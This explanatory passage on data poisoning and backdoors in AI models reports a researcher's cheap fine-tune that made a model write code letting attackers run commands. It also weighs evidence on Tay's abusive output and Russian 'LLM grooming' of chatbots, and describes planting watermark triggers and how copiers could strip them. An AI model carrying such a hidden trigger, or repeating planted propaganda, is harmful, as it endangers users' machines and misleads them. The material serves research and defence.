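An attacker can also poison a model and publish it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a downloadable model on ten poisoned examples. The model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She controlled the training, and a real attacker would still have to persuade people to use the model.

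### Looking for real attacks

No publicly confirmed incident outside research meets all three conditions for functional poisoning. Somebody must have altered the training data, the model must have acquired a specific behaviour as a result, and it must have continued to do its main task about as well as before.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks that used expired domains. In one collection, they checked every domain with more than ten images to see whether both its owner and its images had changed. They found one such domain, which belonged to a company that resells domains and was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. In a talk, Carlini (2023) said there were about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no "real" attacks.

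Two of the four "real-world" cases that Hershkovitz presents are research projects. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison any public dataset. The other is an experiment in which researchers tried to make a model worse at predicting doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. The remaining two cases are Tay and a network of Russian propaganda sites.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day. Hershkovitz reports that Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets within 16 hours, including some that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but never explained what it was.

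Tay probably meets the first condition, since Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations, but without a technical account it isn't clear how much of its abusive output came from learning. It only partly meets the second, because the attackers pushed it towards offensive language in general, without a trigger or a defined task. It clearly fails the third, because its job was to hold friendly conversations in public, and it did that so badly that Microsoft shut it down.

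### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish very large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. Some researchers believe it is aimed mainly at AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, by the researchers who coined the term, describes this only as the network's "potential intent".

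Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include imitation Wikipedias and reference sites built for AI developers to scrape, more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, they show that someone is trying to alter training data, but not that any model has changed as a result.

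DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found pages from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The audit also found signs that language models had absorbed some of the material. Developers filter the archive before training, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

Hershkovitz goes further and states that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". The evidence includes more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and chatbots that gave no warning about the network's content. But a chatbot can repeat a claim it has just found through web search, without having been trained on it. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that the network targets chatbots' "retrieved data".

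Later studies also point to retrieval:

- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small study. They attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.
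- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two language models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. The researchers deliberately chose topics with a data void, so this isn't the rate for ordinary questions.

A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions with web search switched off. If the claims disappeared, they came from retrieval. Otherwise, the next step would be to compare the model with one trained the same way but without the network's pages, since the same claims may appear elsewhere on the web. The Pravda case may meet the first condition, but nobody has yet run the tests that would show whether it meets the second. Chatbots that repeat the propaganda still answer other questions normally, but that isn't evidence of poisoning if their parameters never changed.

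### Weaker reports

*AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a covert industry in China that puts false data and backdoors into large models. The summary is AI-generated and names no model. It also describes the attacks as degrading performance, which would fail the third condition, that the model keeps doing its job.

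*Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the most popular trending repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Malware in a download is dangerous, but it isn't poisoned training data. In the surveys it checked, the company found no figures for how often poisoning happens.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because successful functional poisoning is hard to notice. Suppose there had been 20 attacks and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering each one. The chance that they would have found none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they had a 50% chance of discovering each attack, it would be about one in a million. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore evidence against a large number of easily discovered attacks, but not against a few well-hidden ones.

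### Planting a behaviour to prove ownership

An owner can use the same technique to show that somebody has copied a model. The owner plants a harmless hidden behaviour, called a watermark, and later checks whether a suspect model has it too. For an image classifier with ten labels, the procedure could be:

1. Make 20 unusual images and draw a label for each at random.
2. Include them in the training data, so that the model memorises the labels.
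3. Publish a cryptographic hash of the images and labels before releasing the model.
4. Submit the images to the suspect model and count how many of the labels match.

A model with no connection to the owner's has a one in ten chance of matching each label, however it classifies the images, because the owner drew the labels at random. The probability of at least k matches out of n by luck is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

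where p is 0.1 here and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. An unrelated model would match two labels on average. If the suspect matches 10, P is about 0.000007, or 1 in 140,000. The owner can therefore make a strong case even if the copier's later training has erased half of the watermark.

Ge and colleagues found that clean models also have effective triggers. Without the published hash, a dishonest claimant could therefore search somebody else's model for inputs that produce particular labels, then claim to have planted them. The hash shows that the owner chose the images and labels before the suspect model appeared.

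The owner of a dataset can run a similar test on a language model. They generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to insert into the published text, and keep the other 999 secret. If a suspect model assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the others, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,000. The owner needs access to the model's probabilities, and the string must have appeared in the training data often enough for the model to memorise it.

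This test is more reliable than ordinary membership inference because the owner chooses the string at random. Ordinary membership inference requires guessing how a model would treat a text it hadn't been trained on, and Mangaokar and colleagues showed in 2025 that poisoning can distort its results. In the random-string test, other training data can't raise the false-alarm rate above 1 in 1,000 as long as it was produced without knowledge of which string the owner chose. An attacker might still hide a genuine match by making the model assign the published string a low probability.

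A match shows that the model learned from the marked text, but not where its developer got the text. The developer could have collected the dataset from another website where someone had reposted it. A watermark in a model is technically a backdoor, so a copier can try to remove it with the same pruning and fine-tuning that defenders use against attacks.
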